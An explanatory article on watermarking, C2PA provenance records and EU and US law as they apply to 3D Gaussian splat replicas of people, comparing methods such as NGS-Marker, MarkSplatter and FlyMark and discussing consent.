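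The fourth step avoids using the injector directly, which works badly. Applying it patch by patch produced seams at the edges, and applying it repeatedly to overlapping patches caused distortion to build up. These methods recovered only 58% and 69% of a 16-bit message.

Qin and colleagues tested the method on the hardest common case, in which someone has copied part of a marked model into an unmarked scene. Accuracy was 99.1% for 8-bit messages, 97.9% for 16-bit and 94.7% for 24-bit. PSNR against the unmarked model was 39.6 to 41.8 dB, an error of 2 to 3 brightness steps out of 255. Marking took 4 minutes for a small model of a person with 42,512 Gaussians and 35 minutes for a garden with about 589,000. The method also works on moving scenes, with 98.2% accuracy for a 16-bit message.

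An owner can use both kinds of mark at once. Qin and colleagues combined theirs with GuardSplat, a 2025 method that marks rendered views. The picture decoder recovered 99.1% of its message, and the Gaussian decoder recovered 97.4%. PSNR was 39.5 dB, about the same as with either method alone.

### Marking in seconds

MarkSplatter, the method of Huang, Luo and colleagues, watermarks 3D models without adjusting each one separately. It renders a model from four sides, and a reconstruction network turns the four pictures into a grid of 65,536 cells with one Gaussian in each. Because the grid is laid out like an image, another network can write the message into its colours in a single pass, making smaller changes where they would be more noticeable. To read the message from a picture, the extractor identifies the pixels that belong to the marked object and uses only those.

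Marking one model takes about 2.5 seconds, compared with 117 seconds for GaussianMarker in the same tests.

| Method | Decoder reads | Payload | Bit accuracy | PSNR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GaussianMarker | Rendered views | 48 bits | 90.9% | 32.7 dB |
| MarkSplatter | Rendered views | 48 bits | 93.4% | 34.0 dB |
| SemGuard | Rendered views | 48 bits | 98.7% | 42.3 dB |
| NGS-Marker | Gaussians | 24 bits | 94.7%, on part of a scene | 39.6 dB |

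The first two rows come from Huang, Luo and colleagues, who compared marked pictures with the source pictures. The other two rows compare a marked model with the same model unmarked, which is an easier standard.

MarkSplatter is fast because it replaces the model with a new one. The new model has 65,536 Gaussians however many the original had, and in the tests their colours didn't change with viewing direction. Fixed colours may be acceptable for a toy or a chair, but they would flatten the highlights in a person's eyes. An animatable head would also lose the record of which triangle of the face mesh each Gaussian belongs to, so someone would have to reattach them all before animating it.

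### What 95% bit accuracy means

Suppose a decoder gets each bit right 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it reads a 48-bit message perfectly is

$$0.95^{48} \approx 0.085$$

or about 8.5%. An owner who insisted on a perfect match would fail to recognise their own model more than nine times in ten.

So owners accept a partial match, and the question is how partial. An unmarked file gives the decoder nothing to read, so each bit it returns is in effect a coin toss. The chance that a random 48-bit string matches the owner's message in at least 40 places is

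$$\sum_{k=40}^{48} \binom{48}{k} \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{48} \approx 1.7 \times 10^{-6}$$

or about 1.7 in a million. A marked file, on the other hand, gives at least 40 correct bits 99.94% of the time. A cut-off of 40 therefore rarely misses a marked file and rarely accuses an unmarked one.

Watermark matching works less well at scale. A marketplace that checked a million unmarked files against one owner's mark should expect one or two false matches, or about 1,700 if it checked against the marks of 1,000 owners. The calculation is also optimistic because it assumes that errors are independent, and real errors aren't. A decoder that averages 95% accuracy may read one scene perfectly and get 80% on the next.

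Qin and colleagues use a much looser cut-off in their tests, counting a Gaussian as protected if more than 75% of the bits read from the patch around it match. A random string passes about 1% of the time with 16 bits and about 3.5% of the time with 8 bits. That is accurate enough to highlight the suspicious part of a scene, but an owner who wants to accuse somebody should use a stricter rule or a longer message.

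The other remedy is error correction. Its simplest form is to write every bit several times and take a majority vote. With three copies of each bit, the chance of reading a bit correctly rises from 95% to 99.3%. The same 48 slots then hold only a 16-bit message, but the decoder reads the whole message correctly 89% of the time.

*FlyMark* (Luo, Li and Wan, 2026) uses far more repetition. The software places a virtual observer at 24 points around the model and looks in 825 directions from each. For each direction, it averages the brightness of the Gaussians inside a narrow cone. It then shifts their base colours, by at most 2% of the full range, so that the average lands on an even step of a scale to encode a 0 or an odd step to encode a 1. A secret key sets where the scale starts for each cone. The 19,800 readings provide up to about 620 votes for each of the 32 bits, though the software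 ignores cones that contain too few Gaussians.

(The 825 directions come from a published map of a fruit fly's light-sensing cells. The attraction is that anyone can look the list up years later and nobody can tamper with it. An ordinary list of evenly scattered directions also worked, with 95.9% accuracy against the fly's 99.3%.)

In Luo and colleagues' main test, FlyMark recovered 953 of 960 bits. They claim ownership only when at least 30 of a watermark's 32 bits match, which random bits would do about once in eight million tries. Every marked model in the main test met that threshold, and none of five million trials with wrong keys matched more than 29 bits. On nine real scenes, though, accuracy averaged 96.6%, or 30.9 of 32 bits, so some of those models may have fallen below the threshold.

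They also reran three rival methods. GaussianMarker kept its accuracy, at 98.8%, but 3D-GSW, another method for rendered views, reached 86.7% and GuardSplat only 62.1%. In Shi and colleagues' table, 3D-GSW and GuardSplat score about 98% and 99% at 32 bits. Researchers have little reason to tune a competitor's software carefully, so the true accuracies may lie between the two sets of results. A buyer should still want a test by people who have no method of their own.

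### What copying and editing do to a mark

The image tests below come from Huang, Luo and colleagues, who used 32-bit messages. The last three rows come from Qin and colleagues, who compared their method with 3D-GSW, GaussianMarker and GuardSplat.

| What someone does | Mark read from rendered views | Mark read from the Gaussians |
|---|---|---|
| Compresses a rendered picture heavily (JPEG quality 40) | GaussianMarker 72%, MarkSplatter 89% | Not readable from a picture |
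| Crops away up to half of a rendered picture | GaussianMarker 59%, MarkSplatter 87% | Not readable from a picture |
| Moves part of the model into another scene | 49% to 51% | NGS-Marker 98% |
| Tells an AI editor to turn a man into a clown | 69% to 77% | NGS-Marker 91% |
| Attacks the mark, knowing how the method works | 57% to 73% | NGS-Marker 66% to 94% |

Of the changes in the table, moving part of a model is the most worrying for captures of people. A thief who wants to put someone's face on another body needs only the head, and splat files are easy to cut up. The marks in rendered views fail completely because most of the picture given to the decoder is unmarked, and shortening the message to 8 bits didn't help. Qin and colleagues didn't test MarkSplatter, which might do better because its extractor first searches for the marked pixels.

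NGS-Marker still works on patches of about 2,048 Gaussians or more. The head avatars that Ren and colleagues make from one photo have roughly 80,000 Gaussians, so in principle an ear copied into another model could still carry the whole watermark message.

Pruning, or deleting Gaussians, is a common way to shrink a file and an obvious way to attack a mark. NGS-Marker read 97% of its bits after random deletion of up to half the Gaussians, but its developers had used random deletion when writing the mark. FlyMark averaged about 77% across a range of random deletions, far below its own cut-off of 30 bits in 32. It did much better when colour was compressed, reading 98% to 99% of its bits after the colour values were stored at lower precision or the 45 values that make colour depend on viewing direction were dropped. This is because the mark sits in the base colours, which compression tools keep.

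Editing can also be an ordinary part of using a model. An AI editor that repaints a face changes many of the numbers that carry the watermark. *RDSplat* (2025) proposes a watermarking method designed to survive AI edits to the model or its pictures.

### Rebuilding the model from its pictures

A model fitted to rendered views contains none of the original file's Gaussians. In the closest published tests, researchers watermark photographs, build a splat from them, and then look for the mark in images rendered from the splat. Shi and colleagues list five image watermarks tested this way, and four of them had bit accuracies between 52% and 59% with 48-bit messages, little better than guessing. Huang, Luo and colleagues got similar results with two methods, 63% and 51%.

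The fifth, StegaStamp, kept 84%. For a 48-bit mark, that is just over 40 bits, so with the cut-off of 40 from the earlier example, an owner would still recognise the model about six times in ten. StegaStamp was designed to survive printing and re-photographing, which may explain why it survives another change of medium.

These tests may understate how well a watermark in rendered views survives. Marks added to each photo separately may not match from one angle to the next, so fitting a 3D model averages much of them away. A mark that comes from a single 3D model is more consistent between angles, so a new model fitted to the rendered views could retain more of it.

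A mark in the Gaussians is less likely to survive copying. NGS-Marker is designed so that the marked model renders the same as the unmarked one. The closer the match, the less of the mark the rendered images contain for a new model to copy. Neither kind of mark seems likely to survive if the copier uses a one-photo avatar system, which predicts most of the head from what it learned from other people's faces.

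### A study of removal

*Can Protective Watermarking Safeguard the Copyright of 3D Gaussian Splatting?* (Huang, Guo and colleagues, November 2025) tests an attack on three watermarking schemes. Instead of a string of bits, these schemes hide an entire second 3D scene inside the visible one, which the owner can reveal as proof. The attack picks out the Gaussians that probably belong to the hidden scene and deletes them. The table gives averages over the study's nine test scenes.

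| Scheme | Hidden scene, before and after | Visible scene, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Splats in Splats | 26.5 dB, 10.0 dB | 26.7 dB, 25.1 dB |
| GS-Hider | 22.9 dB, 12.0 dB | 25.8 dB, 25.1 dB |
| SecureGS | 23.1 dB, 16.7 dB | 26.6 dB, 25.3 dB |

At 10 dB the typical pixel is wrong by about 80 brightness steps, so almost nothing of the hidden scene remains. SecureGS resisted best. Huang, Guo and colleagues report that the visible scene lost less than 1 dB, but on these averages that is true only for GS-Hider. Still, a loss of 1.6 dB would deter few thieves. Crude methods did much worse. Against Splats in Splats, random deletion lowered the quality of the visible scene by about 3 dB and that of the hidden scene by only 2 dB.

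The results don't carry over directly to bit strings, which need far fewer Gaussians than a second scene and can share the ones that draw the picture. But later developers have begun testing their own marks against deliberate removal. Luo and colleagues measured both the loss of bits and the damage to the model, since an attack that ruins the model isn't much of a threat. FlyMark kept 97% of its bits when an attack lowered picture quality by at most 2 dB. Two more targeted attacks lowered quality by only about 1.3 dB but left 64% and 71% of the bits correct. That is 20 to 23 bits, short of the 30 needed to claim ownership.

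Another approach is to make the mark visible but hard to find. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Seeing a Watermark through Insects*, place a small letter inside a narrow tunnel of Gaussians, so that it is legible only from one camera position, which the owner keeps secret. An AI model shown pictures from that position recognised the letter in 91% to 100% of cases. Turning the camera by a twentieth of a degree hid it almost every time. After 20% of the Gaussians were deleted at random, 79% of the letters were still legible. But the structure has only about 540 Gaussians, and anyone who found it could delete it.

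### Who is the attacker?

Deng and colleagues think the field's main weakness is unclear security goals, more than the techniques for hiding watermarks. Most papers test whether a watermark survives accidental changes such as noise, blur, cropping and rotation, but seldom state who the attacker is or what that person has. Deng and colleagues propose answering the same yes-or-no questions for each method. Does the attacker have the marked file, the original, the marking software or the detector? Can they send files to the detector and see the result? Do they know the secret key?

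Whether a watermark survives depends partly on what the attacker has. Someone who records a virtual showroom from a screen has only pictures. A contractor who received the model has the file, and may be able to compare it with another contractor's copy. Someone who has the detector can try small changes and check whether they weaken the mark.

Public detectors are common in the research. Of the six methods that Deng and colleagues compare, four rely on one, in several cases HiDDeN. Public detectors let other researchers repeat the tests and compare methods fairly. But the music industry tried something similar in 2000, when the Secure Digital Music Initiative, a project to protect recordings, let outsiders submit files to its watermark detector. The researchers who took part had neither the unmarked songs nor a description of the method, and they still found ways past it.

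Keeping the detector private is safer, but Deng and colleagues don't think it is enough. If the software is the only secret, a single leak exposes every model it has marked. A secret key is easier to protect and replace, and it allows everything else about the method to be public.

Qin and colleagues tested NGS-Marker against a deliberate attacker who knew how it worked and trained a copy of its extractor, but had to guess the message length and patch size. When the attacker guessed wrong, 79% to 94% of the bits survived, compared with 66% when the guess was right. These two settings are a poor substitute for a key because they have only a few sensible values, and an attacker can try them all.

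FlyMark uses a key, and so does a simple scheme that Deng and colleagues built as a baseline. Their scheme spreads a message over many of the file's numbers, using one key to choose where the message goes, another to tie it to an ownership claim, and a third to scramble it. At medium strength, the pictures measured 45.0 dB with a 32-bit message and 42.1 dB with a 64-bit one. Reading the message requires comparing the file with the original model, so the scheme suits an owner with good archives better than a platform checking uploads.

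Keys also help prevent false accusations, because if anyone can write a mark, an attacker can plant someone else's. A former partner who makes a sexual replica could add the victim's own mark so that she appears to have made the file herself.

### Whom does the mark serve?

All of these schemes protect the owner of a 3D model. They also protect the person scanned when that person is the owner, or when the owner has promised to protect them. A performer who commissions a scan can mark it and later show that a file for sale online came from it. A studio can give each contractor a copy with a different mark, so that it can trace a leaked scan to the contractor who received it. This also benefits the actor in the scan, even though the studio owns the file. Deng and colleagues call this tracing method forensic watermarking and describe it as the one use of watermarks that has succeeded in practice,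 mainly for films.

Someone who builds a replica from a stranger's holiday photo owns the file and has no reason to mark it. If he does, the mark proves only that he made the file, not that the person in the photo agreed. A thief might even use a mark to support a claim to own the replica.

The person captured benefits only if the software adds a mark whether or not its user wants one. *GaussianSeal* (2025) builds the mark into a network that generates 3D models, so its output is marked from the start. Avatar developers have promised such marks since at least 2024, when *Generalizable and Animatable Gaussian Head Avatar* (2024) described a plan to add invisible marks to its videos that would store information about whoever made each video. Such marks are safest when a company runs the software on its own servers, because the user can't switch off the marking step and never holds an unmarked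 copy.

A watermark needs only 16 bits to identify which of 65,536 software products made a model, but 30 bits to identify one user account among a billion. At 95% bit accuracy, a decoder reads all 30 bits correctly only about one time in five, and a single wrong bit points to a different person's account. Any watermark that identifies users therefore needs strong error correction, which requires either a much longer mark or a shorter message.

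Default marks would also need a detector that victims, platforms and police can use, but wider access makes it easier for an attacker to practise on it. Deng and colleagues suggest a checking service that requires users to log in, limits the number of queries and keeps the key secret. A victim could submit a file or screenshot to learn which program made it. Provenance records and legal duties to label AI-generated content would work alongside such a service, but they depend on data that travels openly with the file.

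### Almost no tests on people

The main tests of these methods use objects, rooms, gardens and landscapes, apart from Qin and colleagues' one model of a person. This applies to the six methods that Deng and colleagues compare, NGS-Marker, FlyMark, SemGuard, the tunnel method, and the removal study. The test sets include computer-generated moving figures, but none of the eleven papers reports a test on an animatable avatar of a real person.

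Only one of Qin and colleagues' four test scenes shows a person, and it is the smallest. The subject is a motionless man whom an AI editor later turned into a clown. They average their main results over all four scenes, so the clown edit gives the only separate result for a human subject.

Watermarks can be harder to read from an avatar than from a rigid object such as a chair, because opening the mouth or raising an arm moves thousands of Gaussians relative to one another. FlyMark averages brightness inside fixed cones, and a raised arm puts different Gaussians into them, so an owner might have to return the avatar to its original pose before reading the mark. NGS-Marker relies on the arrangement of neighbouring Gaussians, which changes around the lips and eyelids whenever the face moves. Marks that change only colour, such as SemGuard's, should survive movement better because the colours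 move with the Gaussians, but their decoders would still have to handle expressions that weren't in their training data.

The masks that stop avatars from fooling face recognition can also damage watermarks. The recommended mask in AEGIS changes base colours by up to 14 brightness steps out of 255. FlyMark changes them by at most about 5, and larger disturbances make its readings unreliable. Someone who wants both would have to apply the mask first and the mark afterwards. A thief who masked a stolen avatar to hide whose face it was could erase the owner's mark without knowing it was there.

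## Can provenance records follow a capture into 3D?

A provenance record can follow a capture of a person into 3D, but only if every program that changes the file signs a new record. Few programs are likely to, because C2PA, the main open standard, doesn't define how to put a record inside the usual 3D formats. A record that survives the whole process shows where a model came from and how people edited it, but not whether the person in it agreed.

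### What a record contains

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), the industry group behind the standard, has more than 500 members, according to *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (C2PA, 2026). Unlike a watermark, a C2PA record is a block of openly readable data that software attaches to the file.

C2PA's *Content Credentials*, the technical specification, builds the record out of assertions, which are statements about the file. One assertion might name the camera and another list the edits. One of them has to contain a hash, a short number that software computes from the file's bytes. A claim ties the assertions together, and the camera or program that makes the record signs the claim with a private key. To check a record, a program does the following:

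1. It recomputes the hash from the file and compares it with the one in the record.
2. It checks that nobody has changed the assertions since the claim was signed.
3. It checks the signature against the signer's certificate.
4. It checks that an issuer on a trusted list stands behind the certificate, and that the certificate was valid at the time of signing.

C2PA recommends the SHA-256 hash, which changes completely if a single byte is altered. Changing the opacity of one Gaussian in a splat of a million alters only 4 of about 236 million bytes, but the provenance record no longer matches. Saving the same Gaussians in a different order also breaks the match, although the picture stays the same. A watermark would still be readable after either change.

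A record can also list source files, which the C2PA standard calls ingredients. C2PA's implementation guidance explains three labels for them. "parentOf" is for a file that someone opened, edited and saved. "componentOf" is for pieces assembled into something new, such as clips in a film. "inputTo" is for material fed into a generative AI model, such as a prompt or a starting image. If a source has its own record, the new record can include it, so a viewer can trace the file back step by step.

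### Two hundred photos become a dance video

Suppose a studio takes 200 photos of a dancer with cameras that sign every picture. Each JPEG then carries its own provenance record, which anyone can check.

Next, software fits a splat to the photos. The splat is a new file with different bytes, so none of the 200 records matches it. The capture software has to sign a new record that lists the photos as sources. "inputTo" seems the best label for them because the specification defines it to cover any computational process, although C2PA's own examples come from generative AI. If the software doesn't sign, the splat has no provenance record, and nothing connects it to the signed photos even if the studio keeps them in the same folder.

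Even a signed record doesn't prove that a splat was made from the photos it lists. The hash ties the record to the splat, but the list of sources is only the signer's statement. A dishonest studio could list 200 genuine photos and attach a model with a different face. Someone who has the photos could catch this by rendering the model from each camera position and comparing the renders with the photos. Fitting the splat again would not be a reliable test, since two runs of the same software rarely produce identical files.

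The photos themselves can also be misleading, because a signing camera signs whatever reaches its sensor, including a picture on a monitor. A forger could rotate a 3D replica on a screen and photograph it from every side, and the camera would sign each photo. Some cameras record depth to guard against this.

An artist then edits the splat, deleting a smear behind the dancer's ear and darkening her jacket. The splat no longer matches its record, so the editing program has to sign a new one that lists the earlier version as the parent. Otherwise, a checker can only report a mismatch, the same result it would give if someone had replaced the face.

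An animator attaches the model to a body mesh and drives it with video of another dancer. Because this changes the file again, the animation program needs to sign a new record that lists the edited splat as the parent and the other dancer's video as an input. Leaving out the video would be the most misleading omission in the process, because the history would lead back to 200 genuine photos of the first dancer and viewers could reasonably think that she performed the steps.

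Finally, a renderer turns the animation into an MP4 video and signs it, listing the animated model as a source. Records work best at this step because MP4 is a supported format. The record can also mark which part of the picture is synthetic. C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identity synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026) gives the example of a face replaced inside a rectangle between 32.5 and 47 seconds. If the renderer doesn't sign the video, it has no record of where it came from.

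The finished video's history contains 204 records: 200 for the photos and one each for the splat, the edit, the animation and the video. C2PA recommends signing only at significant moments, such as an export, because signing takes effort and shorter histories are easier to check.

A break in the middle is hard to notice. If the editing program doesn't sign, the animation program receives a file without a valid record, but it can still list that file as a source. The checker then reports the source's provenance as unknown, which doesn't count as a failure. The video has a valid record, but its history starts at the animation and omits the 200 photos. C2PA (2025) accepts such gaps on the grounds that people can still trust the file because of who signed it last. That is reasonable for a newspaper's photo but much less so for a replica, where the missing part may be the evidence that the person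 was ever in the studio.

The video's record may not last long either. C2PA's guidance warns that social media platforms often remove or corrupt such data when they resize an upload. C2PA's remedy is to keep a copy of the record online and find it again through an invisible watermark or a fingerprint, which is a description computed from the content. For a 3D file, that remedy depends on watermarks with known weaknesses.

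### Which 3D files can hold a record

Version 2.3 of the specification, from December 2025, lists the file types that can hold a record, including common image, video and audio formats, PDF, fonts and plain text. That version added live video, text documents, OGG audio and large AVI files, according to C2PA's announcement. None of the main 3D formats is on the list. PLY is the usual format for raw splats, and SPZ is a compressed splat format. glTF, often packed into a single GLB file, is widely used to deliver 3D models to web pages and apps. USD is a scene format that came from film production.

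C2PA has since released version 2.4, the basis for its July 2026 white paper about AI content. The paper's worked examples cover images, PDF documents, audio and video, but no 3D files. The system for marking the AI-made parts of a file uses flat shapes (rectangles, circles and polygons), time ranges, page numbers and text passages. Someone signing a splat therefore has no standard way to record that software generated the back of the person's head.

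Many developers add C2PA support through the group's open-source library, the C2PA Rust SDK. The SDK's *Asset handler architecture guide*, written for version 0.84.0, lists the formats the library can process.

| File type | In version 2.3 of the specification | In the library, version 0.84.0 |
|---|---|---|
| JPEG, PNG | Yes | Yes |
| MP4 video | Yes | Yes |
| PLY, SPZ | No | No |
| glTF, GLB | No | No |
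| USD | No | No |
| USDZ, a ZIP package of USD files | Only as one of the "other ZIP-based formats" | No |

For everything else, the standard offers a sidecar, a separate file that holds the record and is stored alongside the model. The library can read and write sidecars, so a studio could sign a PLY file today. But a sidecar is easy to lose. A marketplace that accepts only model files won't take it, and someone who emails the PLY will probably forget to attach it. Storing the record online avoids this only if the recipient knows where to look.

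A ZIP archive is another option, because the specification explains how to put a record inside one and hash every file in it. A studio could pack the 200 photos, the camera positions and the splat into an archive and sign it. That would suit an expert who has to hand everything to the other side in a court case. It doesn't help once someone extracts the splat, as most people would before opening it. The library also has no handler for ZIP files, so the studio would need other software.

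Some moving captures may already be able to carry provenance records. The specification accepts other formats built like MP4, and an existing MPEG standard stores compressed volumetric video that way. A 4D capture stored this way could carry a record in the same place as an ordinary video does, but most splat tools don't use that format.

Adding the missing formats doesn't look technically difficult. For each format, the specification would have to state where the record goes and which bytes the hash covers. A GLB file consists of labelled chunks, and programs must skip any chunk whose type they don't recognise, so a record could go in a chunk of its own. PLY and SPZ would need more thought, since many programs read them in a fixed way. In the library, adding a format takes one new handler and changes to a few existing files.

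Conversion would remain a problem because it always changes the file's bytes, so the converter has to sign as well. According to *3D Assets* (2026), a set of conference slides from the Metaverse Standards Forum, Adobe publishes free plugins that let USD software work with seven other formats, including PLY, SPZ and glTF. Adobe helped to found C2PA, so its plugins are an obvious place to start signing conversions.

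### What splat and avatar formats store about rights

Khronos, the industry group that maintains glTF, has been adding Gaussian splats to the format through an extension called KHR_gaussian_splatting. The forum's July 2026 slides present splats as a recent development in both glTF and USD, and the shared part leaves out fields that only one program uses. The extension specifies how to store splats so that different programs draw them alike, but it has no fields for provenance or consent.

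The avatar extensions are less advanced and had not yet reached the release-candidate stage in July 2026. Khronos is developing them with the VRM Consortium, which maintains an avatar format from Japan. They cover facial expressions, skeletons, reference poses, where a character looks and which parts a first-person camera should hide. The slides list verifying identity and ownership as an unsolved challenge, and standard metadata for attribution, licensing and usage rights as a future topic.

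Two existing features come closer to a consent field. Khronos Group's *KHR_xmp_json_ld* is a finished glTF extension that records information such as a file's author, licence and creation date. A studio could use it to write that a model is for one exhibition only. VRM goes further, with fields for who may perform as the avatar and whether commercial, sexual or violent use is allowed. These fields would make sense for a 3D replica too, but they are filled in by the avatar's author, who may not be the person it shows. Neither feature includes a signature, so anyone with the file can change "no" to "yes" in a text editor.

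Several of the C2PA library's handlers can write a link to an online record into the same kind of metadata that the glTF extension stores. No handler does this for glTF yet, but if one did, a glTF splat could contain a link to its own signed record. A checker that followed the link would detect any change to the permissions, provided the hash covered them.

### Signed photos inside the scene

Starling Lab lets viewers check the sources of a 3D scene through what it calls authenticity anchors. These markers inside the scene link elements, such as photos, to source data authenticated with C2PA and other cryptographic methods. The original photos appear in the scene, so someone walking through a reconstructed street can check the evidence there. Starling Lab reasons that trust in the photos carries over to the model.

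That reasoning holds only for the surfaces the photos show, however many anchors the scene contains. A viewer who stands where the camera stood can compare the photo with the model, and would notice a different face or a missing door, but can't check the gaps between photos this way. The anchors could even make matters worse if people trust the whole scene as much as the photographed parts. Starling Lab treats this as an open question, and regards the anchors mainly as a way to study how people judge authenticity in immersive scenes.

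Anchors also need protection against changes to the scene around them. If the photos have valid signatures but the splat has none, someone can alter the splat and leave the anchors in place. Signing the whole scene would fix that, but only until the next edit or conversion.

A better check would use some photos left out of the fitting. The studio could sign all 200 photos, fit the splat to 180 and place the other 20 in the scene as anchors. If the splat matches those 20, that is evidence that it is accurate between the cameras used to fit it. Researchers already use held-out photos to test this.

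Anchors put the original photos of a captured person into every copy of the scene. Someone who agreed to a stylised or masked avatar may not want their unaltered face distributed with it.

### What the EU's AI Act requires

Article 50 of the AI Act contains two duties that could apply to 3D replicas. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain that these duties fall on different parties. Providers, who develop AI systems and put them on the market, must ensure that synthetic image, video, audio or text output carries a machine-readable mark and is detectable as artificial. Deployers, who use AI systems professionally, must disclose that a deepfake is artificial.

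PPC Land, a marketing news site, quotes the Act's definition of a deepfake as AI-generated or manipulated image, audio or video content that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The quoted definition does not mention 3D models.

Whether a 3D model of a real capture counts as AI-generated depends first on the method used to make it. Software that predicts an avatar from one photo is clearly an AI system, and much of its output is synthetic. A splat fitted only to 200 photos of its subject is a harder case, because the optimisation learns nothing from other scenes. The European Commission's 2025 guidance on what counts as an AI system excludes some established optimisation methods, which supports the view that plain splatting falls outside the EU AI Act. On the other hand, splatting software borrows its fitting method from machine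 learning and produces views that no camera took.

Article 50 also exempts systems that only assist with standard editing or don't substantially alter their input. A developer of plain capture software could argue that a faithful splat doesn't substantially alter the photos, but that argument fails for an avatar that performs new movements.

The medium is the other difficulty. An app that turns a photo into an avatar may produce only a 3D file, which isn't on the list. A separate viewer then draws the pictures, which are on the list, but the viewer only blends Gaussians and isn't an AI system. On a literal reading, neither program has to mark anything. A regulator would probably resist that result, since people see only the pictures. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard notes that the Commission's guidelines include virtual reality and digital twins (computer models of real things) when describing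 which systems must mark their output, which suggests that the Commission reads the duty broadly. The guidelines aren't binding, though, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the matter.

Another law firm, William Fry, reports that the guidelines require marks only on final outputs, so a studio probably wouldn't have to mark each working version of the dancer's model. The firm also reports that short-lived content that a game or VR program draws in real time may be exempt if marking it isn't technically feasible and the program informs its users. That exemption could cover a photorealistic avatar in a VR meeting.

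The deepfake duty is easier to apply. The final guidelines widened the notion of a deepfake to cover "digital replicas" and distinctive personal characteristics, according to a summary by the trade association European Outdoor Group, *Commission publishes guidelines on transparency obligations for providers and deployers* (2026). One example is a synthetic avatar of a company's chief executive addressing employees, according to PPC Land. The same avatar in a separate, unrendered 3D file falls outside the literal definition.

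| What someone shares | Provider must mark it | Deployer must label it |
|---|---|---|
| Splat fitted only to photos | Probably not | Probably not |
| Video rendered from that splat | Doubtful | Arguable if the views mislead |
| Avatar file made from one photo | Unclear, because 3D isn't on the list | Unclear, for the same reason |
| Video of that avatar speaking | Yes | Yes, if it could pass for real |

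The person who does the most harm may have no duty to label a replica, because the Act's definition of a deployer excludes people engaged in personal, non-professional activity. A man who makes a sexual replica of his former girlfriend at home, for example, doesn't have to label it. The company behind his software still has to mark the software's output, even if it releases the software under an open-source licence, though the Act exempts systems developed solely for scientific research. Websites that merely host the result aren't deployers either, but the Commission strongly encourages them to keep the marks in place. The disclosure duty is lighter for films and other artistic or satirical works.

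Article 50 has applied since 2 August 2026, as Euronews' *AI-generated label becomes mandatory in the EU for companies* (2026) reported that day. BriefTea's *EU forces AI firms to label synthetic content from today*, a short news digest, gives the start date as 2 December, which is probably when a grace period ends for systems already on the market in August. Companies that break the rules can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of their worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

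The Commission also published a voluntary code of practice on 10 June (European Commission, *Commission publishes Code of Practice on marking and labelling AI-generated content*, 2026). Independent experts wrote it to give companies practical steps for meeting the duties (Munch, *European Commission publishes Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, 2026). Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) describes the guidelines and the code as companion documents. National authorities enforce the rules, so a company with an unusual product, such as a 3D avatar generator, may get different answers in different countries until a court decides.

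A marking method also has to be effective, interoperable, robust and reliable. A C2PA sidecar next to a PLY file probably wouldn't count as robust, because anyone can separate the two without noticing. Under early drafts of the code, companies were to combine signed data with an invisible watermark. They can already do this for video rendered from an avatar, but for the avatar file itself they would have to choose among research methods that their developers have hardly tested on captures of people.

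### Why a valid record doesn't show consent

Suppose a man in a café uses a phone that signs its photos to take 200 pictures of a woman at another table. He builds a splat from them with software that also signs its output. Every hash matches and every signature is valid. The record correctly shows a real capture on a real date, but the woman has no idea the splat exists. By contrast, an actor who signed a detailed contract may have a model with no provenance record because the studio's software doesn't support C2PA.

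A valid C2PA record means that its data are well formed and that nobody has tampered with them. It is not a judgment on whether they are true (C2PA, 2025). The signature comes from the camera or the software, not from the person in the picture. In January 2024, version 2.0 of the core standard removed the entries that identified people, along with one on training and data mining. Its default list of trusted signers covers hardware and software.

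Another group, the Creator Assertions Working Group, now maintains optional statements of this kind. Its *Identity Assertion* (2024) lets someone prove control of a digital identity and document their role in making a file. That suits a photographer or an editor. A dancer could perhaps use it to show that she took part, but not to show which uses she agreed to.

The Creator Assertions Working Group's *Training and Data Mining Assertion* (2024) comes closest to a permission. It lets a person state whether others may use a file for data mining or AI training. Of the five acts that need a captured person's permission, it covers only the training of other models. Because it applies to the file, the photographer can fill it in without asking the subject.

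C2PA's July 2026 white paper advises signers to get consent from whoever wrote a text prompt before including the prompt in a record, because prompts can contain personal information. But its instructions for recording reference images don't mention getting consent from the people shown in them.

The standard allows a consent entry, because any organisation can define its own assertions. A useful entry would name the acts the person agreed to and the date the permission ends, and the person would sign it with their own key. An avatar program could then refuse to animate a model whose entry allows only replay. But a thief would get around this by using a program that doesn't check for the entry.

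Withdrawal of consent is harder to represent. A signed record stays valid indefinitely, and people who hold old copies of a model also hold the old permission. Version 2.3 of the specification added a possible solution by letting a record refer to outside data without a hash, so the data can change after signing. A record could then point to an online register where the person can change their answer. But signers may include such references only as information they have gathered, not as their own statements, so nobody in the record would vouch for the answer.

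A consent record can also expose the person it is meant to protect. Source photos may come with thumbnails, times and camera details, and a consent entry would add a name. The specification lets a later signer remove some of this from a source's record if the new record notes the removal, but the list of edits and the hash must stay. Without a name, nobody can be sure that the key belongs to the person in the model. Checking that would mean comparing the model's face with an identity document, which would involve processing the person's biometric data and need a further consent.

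## Does likeness law reach a 3D replica?

American courts have ruled in favor of people copied as 3D figures since at least 2011, when the figures were video-game characters. Those cases involved companies that sold finished products. Newer laws and bills on "digital replicas" also cover private individuals and free uploads. They cover a video rendered from a 3D replica well, but it is less certain that they cover the unrendered model file. They barely apply to private use.

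### Game characters with real faces

In the United States, people who object to a use of their likeness usually rely on the right of publicity, which comes from state law. All 50 states recognise some version of it, according to the privacy-law blog Byte Back, but the versions vary a lot. Most apply when somebody exploits a person's identity for commercial gain, unless the use is protected speech. Since 2001, California's courts have asked whether the maker transformed the likeness into something that is mainly the maker's own expression.

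The rock band No Doubt spent a day in a motion-capture studio so that the game *Band Hero* could include accurate avatars of its members. The band had agreed to the use of at most three of its own songs. Shortly before the game's release in 2009, it learned that players could unlock the avatars and have them perform any of more than 60 songs, so the singer Gwen Stefani's avatar could sing other bands' songs in a man's voice. In effect, the band had agreed to capture and one kind of animation, but not to the kind the publisher, Activision, had added. A California appeals court ruled in 2011 that the band could pursue its claim against Activision because the avatars were literal copies doing what the band was famous for, and creative work elsewhere in the game didn't change that.

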